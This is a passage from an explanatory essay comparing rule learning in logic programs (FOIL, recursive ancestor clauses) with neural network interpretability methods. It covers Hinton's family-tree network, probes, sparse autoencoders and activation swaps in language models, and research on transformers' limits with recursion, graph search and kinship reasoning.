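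- ancestor(Z,Y) keeps 10 positive cases and no negatives, for a gain of 10 × 2 = 20.
- parent(Z,Y) keeps 6 positive cases and no negatives, for a gain of 6 × 2 = 12.

FOIL therefore chooses the recursive clause. In the two-generation example, both clauses covered everything, so Popper had no such basis for preferring recursion. FOIL can score ancestor(Z,Y) before it has a working definition of "ancestor" because it looks the answer up in the examples. If many ancestor facts are missing from the examples, the score will understate how useful the recursive condition is.

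FOIL can also get stuck because it chooses one condition at a time. *Learning Relations by Pathfinding* (Richards and Mooney, 1992) shows this with the same family. Christopher is Colin's grandparent but not Arthur's. Colin and Arthur both have parents, so requiring the grandchild, Y, to have a parent doesn't separate them. Neither condition of the grandparent clause helps without the other. The paper's system, Forte, searches outward from both people until the paths meet, then adds the whole path at once. With more than 120 training examples, it learned all twelve relations correctly. Without the path search, its accuracy levelled off below 100%.

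### 78 out of 80 against 7 out of 8

Quinlan trained FOIL on 100 of the 104 questions, chosen at random, and tested it on the other four. Each question provides 24 labelled facts, one for each person who might be the answer, and FOIL had to get all 24 right for the question to count as correct. Over 20 trials, each with a new random split, it got 78 of 80 questions right. Quinlan describes this as better than Hinton's 7 out of 8.

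The comparison is too small to show much. If the network's true success rate were the same as FOIL's, 97.5%, it would make at least one mistake in eight questions about 18% of the time. Both systems clearly learned something general about the families, but we can't tell from their scores whether they learned the same thing.

You also can't compare FOIL's clauses directly with Hinton's units, because Quinlan reported how well the clauses did without printing them. But you can easily write clauses that fit the data and compare those.

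### Arthur's father and Charlotte's uncles

Take the question "Who is Arthur's father?" This clause gives the right answer:

- father(X,Y) ← husband(X,Z), mother(Z,Y)

Penelope is Arthur's mother and Christopher is her husband, so Christopher is Arthur's father.

Hinton describes the network's method as a set of "micro-inferences", which use some features of the person and the relation to infer some features of the answer. For Arthur's father, they might be:

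- The answer has the same nationality, which leaves the twelve English people.
- The answer is one generation up, which leaves Christopher, Penelope, Andrew and Christine.
- The answer is in the same branch, which leaves Christopher and Penelope.
- The answer is male, which leaves Christopher.

The two methods agree here but predict different mistakes. The clause returns either Christopher or nobody, so it doesn't predict near misses. The features make his Italian counterpart, Roberto, a near miss, since only nationality separates them. Hinton saw this pattern in all four test questions, where the right person's counterpart in the other family was slightly active.

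Charlotte's uncles are Arthur and Charles. Nationality, sex and generation narrow the answer to those two and James, who is Charlotte's father. The branch of the family doesn't separate James from Charles if James is assigned to the branch he was born into and Charles to the one he married into, because these are the same branch. The two men then match on sex and on every feature Hinton named. Yet the network answered all its training questions correctly, including most or all of those about uncles, so it must have used something else to tell them apart. The features Hinton found are real, but they don't fully explain how the network answers.

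A chain of conditions can find the uncles, though it is easy to get wrong. Richards and Mooney give this clause for an uncle who is a parent's brother, to which they add that X must be male:

- uncle(X,Y) ← parent(Z,X), parent(Z,W), parent(W,Y)

Christopher is a parent of Arthur and Victoria, and Victoria is a parent of Charlotte, so the clause correctly makes Arthur an uncle of Charlotte. But the clause also allows X and W to be the same person. Andrew is a parent of James, and James is a parent of Charlotte, so it makes James an uncle of his own daughter. The clause needs the condition X ≠ W to rule this out.

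A shorter clause gets every uncle in both families right:

- uncle(X,Y) ← husband(X,Z), aunt(Z,Y)

The rule works because both of Charlotte's uncles happen to be married, and it would miss any bachelor uncle. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones ran into the same difficulty with FOIL in *Induction of Logic Programs*. FOIL has to define a list with at most one element, using only lists of up to three elements. Its definition counts a list as short if joining it to itself gives another list in the data. Doubling a list of two gives a list of four, which isn't in the data, so the definition is correct until someone adds longer lists. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones changed FOIL to stop it exploiting the limits of the data in this way, but that change wouldn't help with the bachelor uncle, because the data doesn't include one.

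The clauses do have one large advantage over the network. They work on a third family as soon as you enter the facts about it. Hinton's network has no input units for the new people, so you can't ask it about them.

### Questions with no answer

There are 24 × 12 = 288 possible questions, and 184 of them have no answer. For instance, nobody in the data is Christopher's father. The clauses need no special arrangement for these questions, because they derive no answer. Hinton's network was never trained or tested on such a question.

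If the network had exactly the same activations for Colin and Charlotte, it could still answer every training question about them, because the only sibling questions in training would be about Colin's sister and Charlotte's brother. But it would have to give the same answer for Colin's brother as for Charlotte's brother, which is Colin.

Hinton later worked on a system that made this mistake. In *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton represent each person as a vector and each relation as a matrix. Multiplying Arthur's vector by the matrix for "father" should give a vector close to Christopher's. They argue that a proper test has to include questions with no answer, so they trained the system to signal when it had no answer. It then got every possible question about the original families right.

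On a larger tree, taken from the real family of one of the researchers, Paccanaro and Hinton's model made almost all its errors by treating any child of a person's parents as that person's sibling, which makes people their own siblings. MMDRUM's rule for "brother" had the same fault. Paccanaro and Hinton's model contains vectors and matrices rather than rules, but a rule is still the clearest way to describe this error.

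### Probes and the coin-toss test

Hinton could inspect six units by eye, but a large language model has thousands of activations for each token in each layer, and a single unit often responds to many unrelated things. Probes are one way to search these activations for information about a particular property. A common type, the linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts that the property is present if the total is above a threshold. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property.

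The main objection to probes is that the model may not use the information they find. Suppose you trained a probe to read a person's sex from Hinton's six units. The questions don't require the network to represent sex there. But as long as no two people have exactly the same activations, a flexible enough probe could memorise which patterns belong to men. It would be right every time, and you might conclude that the network represented sex.

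Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, propose a way to check whether a probe is memorising its labels. For the families, you would toss a coin for each person and train the same kind of probe to predict the result. The coin tosses have nothing to do with the network, so a probe that predicts them well must be memorising. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

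They tried this with parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model, giving each word a random tag as the control. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but much less selective. Someone who compared only the accuracies would have picked the first layer as the better source of grammatical information, even though the probes there could rely more on recognising individual words.

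Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. Showing that requires changing the activations and checking how the output changes. In Hinton's network, you could ask for Arthur's father while setting the nationality unit to its Italian value. If the network relies on that unit for nationality, its answer should move from Christopher towards Roberto. Hinton read the features from the weights and didn't report a test like this.

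### Features without labels

With a probe, you have to decide in advance what to look for. You might never have thought of testing for branches of the family. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It is a second network, trained to rebuild the first network's activations from a small number of ingredients. If h is the list of activations, then:

- fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + bᵢ)
- rebuilt h = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

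Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is its direction in the activations. Training adjusts eᵢ, bᵢ, dᵢ and c to make the rebuilt activations close to the real ones, with a penalty that keeps all but a few strengths at zero for any one input. There are usually many more features than activations. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, much as Hinton did with his units. Some then build rules from the named features.

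The names can be wrong, as they can for invented predicates. Hinton suggested avoiding this by listing the people for whom a unit is active, without claiming that it means "old". That is safer, but it gives no information about people who aren't on the list.

Sparse autoencoders have two further problems. Their reconstructions never match the real activations exactly, and the missing part may matter to the model's computation. Their features also depend on the random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in those weights. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features in each autoencoder, only 30% of the features appeared in both. Since a second run would give a rather different list of features, the list from one run can't be treated as the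 set of concepts the model has.

Sparse autoencoders have also done poorly against simple probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two under conditions that ought to favour autoencoders, such as few labelled examples or some wrong labels. The autoencoders did better on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage. This tested how well features help you detect something you already have labels for, so they may still be good for finding things you hadn't thought of.

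The best evidence for these features comes from changing them and watching the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied a method closely related to the sparse autoencoder to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Evidently, a model can use a feature even if that feature is unstable.

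### Swapping people inside a language model

Hinton's network learned two particular families, but a language model can answer questions about a family it has just read about, which is closer to what the clauses do. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, investigated how language models do this. They gave 11 models, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, short descriptions such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." and asked about a relationship that followed from the description. They used four kinds of task, including family trees and comparisons of age, with 14 versions in all.

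Models with more than about ten billion parameters usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. The researchers then combined activations from different descriptions and measured how this changed the probability of each answer, using 50 trials per condition.

In one experiment, they replaced the activations for the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a description of another family, in which Eve is Daisy's daughter. The model then answered that Eve's mother was Alice and her daughter was Carol, so Eve had taken over Beth's whole place in the family. If the activations had stored "daughter of Daisy" as a fact about Eve, the model should have named Daisy as her mother. The models evidently represent a place in the family separately from the name of the person who fills it, much as a clause has variables that anyone can fill.

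The places themselves behave like features. Qin and colleagues subtracted the activations for a name in the first place from those for the same name in the third place, which should give a direction that represents only the change of place. They added this direction to Alice's activations and subtracted it from Carol's. In most of the tasks and models, the answers changed as if Alice and Carol had swapped places.

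Another experiment comes close to a direct contest between the chain of clauses and Hinton's kind of features. When the model reads that Beth has a daughter Carol, it might store only that link and combine it with the other one when someone asks a question. This would be like applying a clause:

- grandmother(X,Y) ← mother(X,Z), mother(Z,Y)

Or it might work out Carol's position straight away, such as "two generations below Alice". Paccanaro and Hinton's vectors work more like this.

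To find out, the researchers wrote a second description, "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." This makes Carol Alice's sister, although the sentence about Carol is unchanged. They then copied the activations for "has daughter Carol" from this description into the original one. The model should now describe Carol as Alice's sister if the activations encode her position in the family, but still as Alice's granddaughter if they encode only her link to Beth.

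The models generally answered as if she were still the granddaughter, which suggests that they rely on the links. But in some conditions the answers shifted partly or entirely to "sister". These exceptions were most apparent in the family trees, so the evidence for the clause is weakest for the relations in Hinton's dataset. Qin and colleagues don't know why the models sometimes rely on positions.

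In a final experiment, the researchers edited a small number of the values associated with Alice. Attention in a transformer finds earlier information by matching one list of numbers, a key, and then retrieves another, a value. After the edit, the model still answered Beth when asked for Alice's daughter, but it answered Daisy when asked for Beth's mother. In a logic program, both answers would come from the same fact, so changing it would change both. The model's answers normally agree, but it evidently uses different stored information for each direction, which the clause would hide.

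Qin and colleagues point out that the model computes its answers from the altered activations, so whatever they find must affect those answers. A separately trained probe can't guarantee that. But the altered activations are mixtures that no real description would have produced, and a model might process them differently from ordinary ones. The results reduce this worry, because the models mostly gave the specific answers that one hypothesis predicted rather than erratic ones. Each description named only three people, though, so no chain had more than two links. A model could pass every test by using a separate method for each two-step relation, without anything like the recursive clause for "ancestor".

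| | Rules | Probes | Features from sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they take in | Facts, with labelled examples or a model's predictions | Activations, with labels for a property someone chose | Activations without labels |
| What they claim | These conclusions follow from these facts | You can read this property from the activations | A few directions at a time make up the activations, and each stands for something |
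| How to test the claim | Compare predictions on new facts, or prove that they always agree | Try random labels, then change the activations and watch the output | Check the rebuilt activations, train again from a new start, then change a feature and watch the output |
| How they fail | They fit the data by luck, or match the answers but not the method | They find information that the model doesn't use | They leave something out, change from run to run, or get the wrong name |

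## Whether transformers learn the recursion in the ancestor rule

Qin and colleagues tested language models on combining at most two family links, which doesn't require recursion. X is an ancestor of Y if you can get from X to Y by following parent arrows. The recursive ancestor clause covers chains of any length, so one way to test a model for recursion is to give it longer and longer chains.

A transformer that answers immediately has a fixed number of layers, however long the ancestor chain is, whereas an ILP program can run for as many rounds as the chain requires.

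### Three times as far with each layer

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, worked out the exact limit of a simplified transformer's ability to decide, for every pair of nodes in a graph, whether a path joins them. The input is a matrix A with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 1 for each node paired with itself. Multiplying A by itself follows two links, as with the parent matrix earlier. Because a walk can also stay where it is, Aᵏ has nonzero entries for exactly the pairs at most k links apart.

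The simplified model consists only of attention layers, and each layer stores its output beside the earlier results instead of adding it to them. If h is everything computed so far, W is the layer's weights and n is the number of nodes, the layer computes:

- ReLU(h W hᵀ) h / n

Here hᵀ is h with its rows and columns swapped. At the start, h consists of the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and A. If W is also an identity matrix, h W hᵀ is I + A², and multiplying that by h gives I + A² and A + A³. One layer therefore covers pairs up to three links apart. The next layer starts from A³ and reaches A⁹ in the same way.

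L layers are enough for every graph with a diameter of at most 3ᴸ, where the diameter is the longest distance between two connected nodes. Ye and colleagues also prove that no model of this kind with non-negative weights is right about every graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1, if the graphs have enough nodes. They didn't restrict the weights in their experiments, but the trained models had the same limits. A two-layer model was at least 99% accurate for pairs up to nine links apart and unreliable beyond that. For a three-layer model, the limit was 27 links.

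You could describe what each layer does with a Horn clause:

- connected(X,Y) ← connected(X,U), connected(U,V), connected(V,Y)

This recursive clause describes one layer well. A two-layer model applies it only twice, so applying it until it produces nothing new would be a mistake.

### Counting neighbours instead

A model can also fail on graphs well within its limit. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs in which each pair of nodes had an 8% chance of being linked. The models got every pair right on almost all new graphs of the same kind. But they got almost no graphs completely right when the graphs were two separate chains of ten nodes, or two separate groups of ten with every node linked to all the others in its group. No path in these graphs is longer than nine links.

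The models had partly learned to count neighbours. In a random graph, two nodes that each have many neighbours are probably connected, so this heuristic often works. It fails on the two groups of ten, where every node has nine neighbours but isn't connected to any node in the other group.

To explain why training produces this heuristic, Ye and colleagues split the simplified model's weights into two parts. One part combines information only along links, by computing powers of A. The other ignores the links and compares how many neighbours the nodes have. Suppose a training graph contains two connected nodes 12 links apart. A two-layer model can't find the path, so the first part gives the pair a score of zero whatever its weights are. Training can then reduce the error only by strengthening the second part. Graphs with separate pieces weaken the second part, because the heuristic predicts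 connections between nodes that have no path between them. Which part dominates depends on how much of the training data lies beyond the model's limit.

This suggests removing the graphs that are too hard from the training data. The ordinary two-layer transformer could handle the two chains when it was trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most nine, and including a few harder graphs did no harm. Training on graphs that were too easy also caused problems. One-layer models have a diameter limit of three, and those trained only on diameters up to two didn't generalise to longer paths.

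### A nine-step model and a five-literal rule

Unlike connectivity, ancestry depends on the direction of the links. In the family where Ann has a second child, Fay, a path through Ann connects Fay and Dee, but neither is the other's ancestor. The calculation above also relies on links that run both ways. With one-way parent arrows, its first step would link people who have a child together, not grandparents and grandchildren. The limit of 3ᴸ therefore doesn't automatically apply to "ancestor".

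Transformers can still follow one-way arrows for many steps. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove that for any k of at least three, some transformer with k layers can check whether a target is within 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps, so six layers are enough for nine steps. But in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), a three-layer model that reads a list of facts was perfect on three-step chains but only 46.1% accurate on four steps and 25.1% on five. Its theoretical limit is four steps, which it can reach only if the facts come in a suitable order.

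Suppose a two-layer model recognised ancestors up to exactly nine generations back. On lines of descent with up to ten people, it would always agree with the recursive ancestor program. An ILP system that fitted rules to those answers and favoured short programs would return the recursive program, which has five literals. The program faithful to the model would have a separate clause for each of the nine generations and 54 literals in total.

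With 11 people, the recursive program and the model would disagree only about whether the oldest is an ancestor of the youngest. As with the earlier network that recognised only children and grandchildren, fidelity would fall as the line got longer, from 99% with 11 people to 86% with 20. A real model might also classify distant pairs by the number of relatives each person has, in which case it could report false ancestors as well as miss real ones.

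### Inside models that search

Researchers can examine a trained transformer's attention layers to find out how it follows a chain. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model to find the path from the root of a 16-node tree to one of its leaves, or end points. The model received each tree's links in random order and got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

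If the tree were a family and the goal were Dee, the model would work upwards from her. The first layer stores each parent's name with the child's. Each later layer can then look up the current person's parent, moving from Dee to Cal, then to Bob, and so on for up to five generations. This is very close to applying the recursive clause once per layer.

Brinkmann and colleagues checked this by replacing a layer's attention output with the output from a different tree that had the same node at the level the layer was supposed to have reached. If the layer only looks up that node, the swap shouldn't affect performance. The model kept nearly all its performance for paths of up to five steps.

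For longer paths, the model uses two other methods. It climbs from several other nodes at once, using the positions of unimportant tokens such as commas, and then joins the resulting path segments. It also favours children of the current node that have children of their own, since the next node on a long path can't be a leaf. The 99.7% accuracy comes from all three methods together. Someone who saw only the answers would probably describe the model with a single recursive rule.

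The limits can also come from the training data. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small six-layer transformers a loop-free graph of one-way links, with a start node and a goal node, and asked for the next node on a path to the goal. The task is equivalent to chaining Horn clauses with one condition each, such as "if Alice is a mammal, Alice has fur". Its difficulty depends on how many steps ahead the model has to look.

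The researchers altered individual attention weights and parts of the input to reconstruct how information moved through the model. For each node, the model keeps a set of other nodes reachable from that node. Each layer merges sets, so in theory the sets can double in size with each layer. The ancestor clause that joins two shorter ancestor chains works the same way.

A model trained on problems requiring up to 12 steps of look-ahead could also handle 13 and 14 steps, but no more. The same kind of model could handle 20 steps if its training included them, so the architecture didn't cause the limit. Saparov and colleagues found that the trained models often didn't merge the largest sets available. The models had more layers than they needed for the training problems, so they could solve those problems without using each layer fully.

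As the graphs grew, the share of successful training runs for eight-layer models fell almost to zero, and making the models bigger didn't reliably help. All of these models were tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence about what a large language model could learn.

### Running the same layer again

A transformer can get more depth by repeating one set of layers as often as necessary. This is closer to a recursive program, which applies the same clause in every round. Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, trained such a model to decide whether one node can reach another along one-way links. Information could move only one link per repetition. After training on paths of one to five links, the model was perfect up to eight links with enough repetitions, but its accuracy was at chance at ten. An ordinary transformer with fixed layers scored 77% at six links and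 was at chance from eight onwards.

A wider version of the repeating model reached 84% at ten links, but no version could handle 12, even with up to 20 repetitions. The model hadn't learned a step that it could repeat reliably that many times. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), more repetitions during training generally allowed models to learn longer chains, though models trained with seven and eight repetitions both stopped at 16 links.

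Chen also found a way to detect when a model uses a heuristic. After one repetition, the model can't have any information about a path 12 links long, so a method that relies only on tracing the path should score 50%. Models that Chen trained to give a good answer after every repetition scored 65% to 69%, probably by using the number of links in the graph or at the starting node. Models trained only on their final answer scored exactly 50%, and they were the only ones that later solved ten-link paths.

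### Writing the steps down

A language model can also overcome the limit of its fixed depth by writing out intermediate steps, because it runs all its layers again for every token. To check whether Ann is an ancestor of Dee, it could write "Bob", then "Cal", then "Dee", using only one parent fact at each step. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees this way, including trees that weren't in its training data.

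Searching down through a family is harder because people can have several children. If the model tries Fay first, it has to return to Ann and try Bob. Ma and Sojoudi prove that two layers are enough for this search on any directed graph. One part of the second layer looks for unvisited children, and another finds the way back. They also prove that training can produce this behaviour if the data is carefully chosen and the first layer is set by hand. The model has a separate place for each node, so the proof covers new graphs of the same size, but not families of every size.

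It is less certain that transformers can learn the recursion from examples. When Saparov and colleagues let their models write out the steps of a search, three layers were enough for every graph size they tried, but larger graphs still took longer to learn.

Writing out a proof before answering can even make a model do worse. In *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026), models judged logical statements whose proofs were longer than those in training. Models that wrote a proof first usually did better when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short. On a narrow set of problems with very long proofs, models that answered immediately did better, by as much as 50 percentage points. Many of the models that wrote proofs never finished them.

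Tong and colleagues also ran a simpler test that closely resembles "ancestor". Given several separate chains of symbols, a small transformer had to judge whether one symbol led to another. Listing the symbols in a chain first helped the transformer generalise to longer distances when there were many chains. But every negative example paired symbols from different chains, so a model could get everything right by learning which symbols belong together without learning which comes first. This is like learning that two people are in the same family line without learning which is the ancestor.

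Written steps can contain shortcuts too. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a transformer to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)),1). One model wrote all its work in a single sequence that it could reread. The other opened a new context for each smaller problem and passed only the answer back.

| Length of the written work, compared with the longest in training | Single sequence | Fresh contexts |
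|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

In another experiment, the researchers arranged the training data so that the final answer always matched a number from an earlier step. The single-sequence model answered every ordinary test question correctly. When they broke the match, its accuracy fell to 7%, and it gave the earlier number in 93% of cases. The model with fresh contexts did not have that number in its context when it produced its answer, and its accuracy was 87%.

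Whether Bob is an ancestor of Dee doesn't depend on who asked or which larger question it is part of. The recursive ancestor clause relies on this, but the single-sequence model hadn't learned it. Fresh contexts build it into the system, so their success doesn't show that a transformer would learn it on its own.

### Tests for recursion

These experiments suggest several ways to tell recursion from a limited version of it, or from a heuristic based on counting neighbours.

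| Test | Full recursion | Recursion up to a limit | Counting neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the chain longer | Answers stay right | Errors start at a particular length | Errors depend on how many relatives people have |
| Remove one link from the only chain between two people | "Yes" changes to "no" | The same, but only within the limit | The answer hardly changes |
| Ask about people in two large, separate families | "No" | "No" | Often "yes" |
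| Stop before information could have travelled the whole chain | No better than guessing | No better than guessing | Often better than guessing |

A model may combine these methods, as the tree-climbing transformer did, so it helps to report results separately for each chain length. Swapping activations can then show which method the model uses at each length.

No finite set of tests can prove that a model would handle chains of every length. A computer running the ancestor program in Prolog would also run out of memory eventually, but you can add memory and run the same two clauses on a longer chain. To extend a two-layer transformer that answers immediately, you would have to add layers and train it again. Repeating layers or writing out steps makes more computation available without retraining, but you still have to check whether the model can use it, as Chen's results on 12-link paths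 showed.

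## Whether language models follow the kinship rules they appear to know

The recursive ancestor clause stops describing a transformer once the chains get too long. But even on short chains, a model that followed Horn clauses about families should give the same answers when you rename the relations. If it has learned the facts in a rule's body, it should also give the conclusion, whoever the people are. In 2026 researchers tested language models for both properties, and the models often failed.

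### The same family in invented words

This clause defines "aunt", leaving out aunts by marriage:

- aunt(X,Y) ← sibling(X,Z), parent(Z,Y), female(X)

If you replace "parent" with "nuk" and "sibling" with "wug" in both the clause and the facts, a logic program derives the same aunts. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, tested whether language models do too.

Pashby generated 500 small families and described each one twice. In the ordinary version, the model read, for example, that Ben is a parent of Eric, that Julia and Ben are siblings and that Julia is female. It then had to name Julia's relationship to Eric. The other version used invented words and defined them for the model. The model read that nuk(x,y) means x is a parent of y and wug(x,y) means x and y are siblings, followed by nuk(Ben,Eric) and wug(Julia,Ben). The correct answer was "aunt" in both versions.

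The first two columns of figures show accuracy when the models answered immediately. The last two come from separate runs in which the models could first write up to 512 tokens of reasoning.

| Model | Ordinary words | Invented words | Ordinary, with reasoning | Invented, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
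| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% |

Without reasoning, all four models did better with ordinary words, by between 5 and 36 points. Qwen3.8-27B had the largest gap, partly because it often gave a word that wasn't on the list of accepted answers, such as "grandchild" instead of "grandson", and did so more often in the invented version. Counting only answers on the list, its gap was 25 points. The other three models nearly always gave an accepted word, so this can't explain their gaps.

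The accuracy gap between ordinary and invented words was widest for relations by marriage in Qwen3.8-27B, at about 50 points, and for great-aunts and great-uncles in Gemma 4 26B, at about 52 points. Great-aunts and great-uncles also account for most of the gap in Qwen3.8-Max. Without the 66 families involving them, the model got 428 of 434 right in ordinary words and 422 in invented ones, which is not a significant difference.

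In one family, Adam and Kevin are married and Iris is Kevin's parent. All four models answered "son-in-law" when asked in ordinary words what Adam is to Iris. In the invented version, three answered "husband", which is Adam's relation to Kevin, and one answered "brother-in-law".

Pashby's explanation is that ordinary kinship words have more "semantic valence". The model has learned many connections between "sister", "parent" and "aunt" from ordinary text, and a one-sentence definition of "nuk" doesn't recreate them. This is plausible, but the invented version was also longer, used brackets and sometimes gave the facts in a different order. A third version with facts like parent(Ben,Eric) would help separate the effect of the words from that of the notation.

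Part of the difficulty seems to be finding the right English word at the end. In a follow-up that added irrelevant relatives to each family, Gemma 4 31B's gap between ordinary and invented words was 35.6 points. The gap fell to 4 points when the prompt listed the possible answers, although the definitions of the invented words hadn't changed. With the same list, Qwen3.8-27B did about 10 points better in invented words than in ordinary ones.

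Replacing familiar names with invented ones had very little effect in *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026), where models played text adventures in which, for example, a guardian's class and role determine which weapon defeats it. This fits Pashby's explanation, because nothing a model has read about rangers would tell it which weapon the game requires, whereas what it has read about parents and siblings is useful in kinship problems.

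### Consequences of facts learned in training

Pashby's models had all the facts in front of them. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, tested facts that models had learned through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new text. They took networks of about 512 people from Wikidata, a public database, and renamed everyone so that the models couldn't already know the answers. They then left out some facts that followed from the rest:

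- Inverse: if Dana's successor is Bram, Bram's predecessor is Dana.
- Converse: if Dana's parent is Bram, Bram's child is Dana.
- Composition: if Dana's parent is Ines and Ines's parent is Vera, Dana's grandparent is Vera.

A single Horn clause covers each of these. For the converse, it is child(Y,X) ← parent(X,Y).

Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned four Gemma and Qwen models with up to 4 billion parameters on two phrasings of the same facts. One names the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", and the other omits her, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both sets of training text also included single facts, such as who Dana's parent is. To test for a missing fact, they gave the model a phrase like "Bram's child is" and checked which name in the family network it assigned the highest probability.

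The models recovered about 1% of the missing inverse and composition facts when the middle person was named, but 45% of the inverse facts and 73% of the composition facts when that person was omitted. Neither phrasing worked for the converse.

Detkov and Thomson explain why the phrasing matters by analysing a simple model that represents each person as a vector and each relation as a matrix, much as Paccanaro and Hinton did. The matrix S represents "successor" and P represents "predecessor". If the text always names the person in the middle, the model can learn each step separately, and nothing requires the result of one step to be a suitable input for the next. If the text omits that person, the model has to apply the second matrix to the result of the first, which encourages S times Dana's vector to match Bram's vector.

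For each person whose facts appear in both directions, going forward and back then returns to the start, so PSx = x. If there are enough such people that their vectors span the whole space, PS must be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The rule therefore works for Dana too, even if the text never named Bram's predecessor. A Horn clause applies to every person, and here the model gets that generality from the geometry of the vectors.

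Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned larger models, versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on Wikipedia-style articles about 1,019 or 4,086 people. With the middle person omitted, the models correctly answered 73% to 90% of questions about held-out facts on grandparents. But one of the articles includes the sentence "Charity Hopkins's mother's father was Andrew Ling", and the test question asks for her maternal grandfather, so a model can answer from that sentence if it knows that the two phrases mean the same thing.

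I find the failures more informative. When the articles gave the two links separately, the models correctly answered at most 0.6% of the held-out questions, although they got 84% to 98% right on facts they had seen. They had learned both conditions of the grandparent clause but not the conclusion that follows from them.

Detkov and Thomson also tested how much such shortcuts matter, using small transformers and abstract data. When the middle step was omitted, removing every training example that led directly to the missing fact lowered accuracy from 92% to 50%, so the shortcut explains some of the accuracy but not all of it.

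The converse fails because parents can have several children. Parents in the Wikidata network have 2.5 children on average, so going from Dana up to Bram and back down may lead to her brother. In artificial families where everyone has one child, a small transformer recovered 99% of the missing facts. With a 10% chance of a second child, it recovered 63%, and with a chance of 75% or more, at most 3%. Adding false child facts to the one-child families lowered accuracy by similar amounts, so in training a second child has much the same effect as a mistake in the data. Additional children don't affect the Horn clause, because it turns every parent fact into a child fact.

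These results come from fairly small models and, for the language models, from one training run per condition. They also concern facts stored during training, and a model that can't recall Bram's child may still work it out easily if the parent fact is in the prompt.

### Stating a rule and using it

You can also ask a language model to state its rule. Most could tell you that an aunt is a parent's sister, but that doesn't show how they identify aunts. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), seven models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to apply them, for example when classifying cases.

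Models can also give the right result without stating the right rule. In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models five examples of a hidden rule for changing lists, such as replacing each of the first two numbers with the sum of the second and third. They asked for the rule in one test and for the result on a new list in another. With lists of three numbers, GPT-4o stated the right rule 41% of the time and gave the right result 68% of the time. For Claude 3.5, the figures were 44% and 79%.

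The models seemed to rely on examples that resembled the new list. With lists of five numbers, GPT-4o was right 84% of the time when every number in each example was within 1 of the corresponding number in the new list. When none was that close, it was right 49% of the time. A model could get some answers right this way without knowing the rule.

These models are old now, and five examples may fit more than one rule. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) avoided the second problem by giving models 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to leave only one possible rule. Each example had seven or eight attributes, of which at most four mattered. The four models they tested, all from 2024 or early 2025, predicted 67% to 83% of new labels correctly. The rules the models stated predicted only 50% to 63% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. These rules usually included nearly every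 attribute, and they gave the wrong label for about a third or more of the examples that the models had labelled correctly.

Liu and colleagues then trained a smaller model to state rules. It learned to give the right rule 96% of the time, but its predictions fell to chance. When they trained it both to state rules and to make predictions, it gave the right rule 97% of the time and the right prediction 98% of the time. This doesn't show that the model uses the rule it states, because it may have learned the two tasks as separate skills.

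Newer models have the same problem. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) tests models that take both images and text. Gemma 4 12B had to work out from a few solved examples whether to answer according to the top or the bottom of an image. It usually named the right rule when asked, but it answered according to the bottom whatever the examples showed. Models including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash played Zheng and colleagues' adventure games. Those that described the rule better also tended to play better, with a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for the seven people who played. Some models, Gemini especially, played fairly well though they could barely describe the rule. In at least one of the games, they were probably copying answers from the examples.

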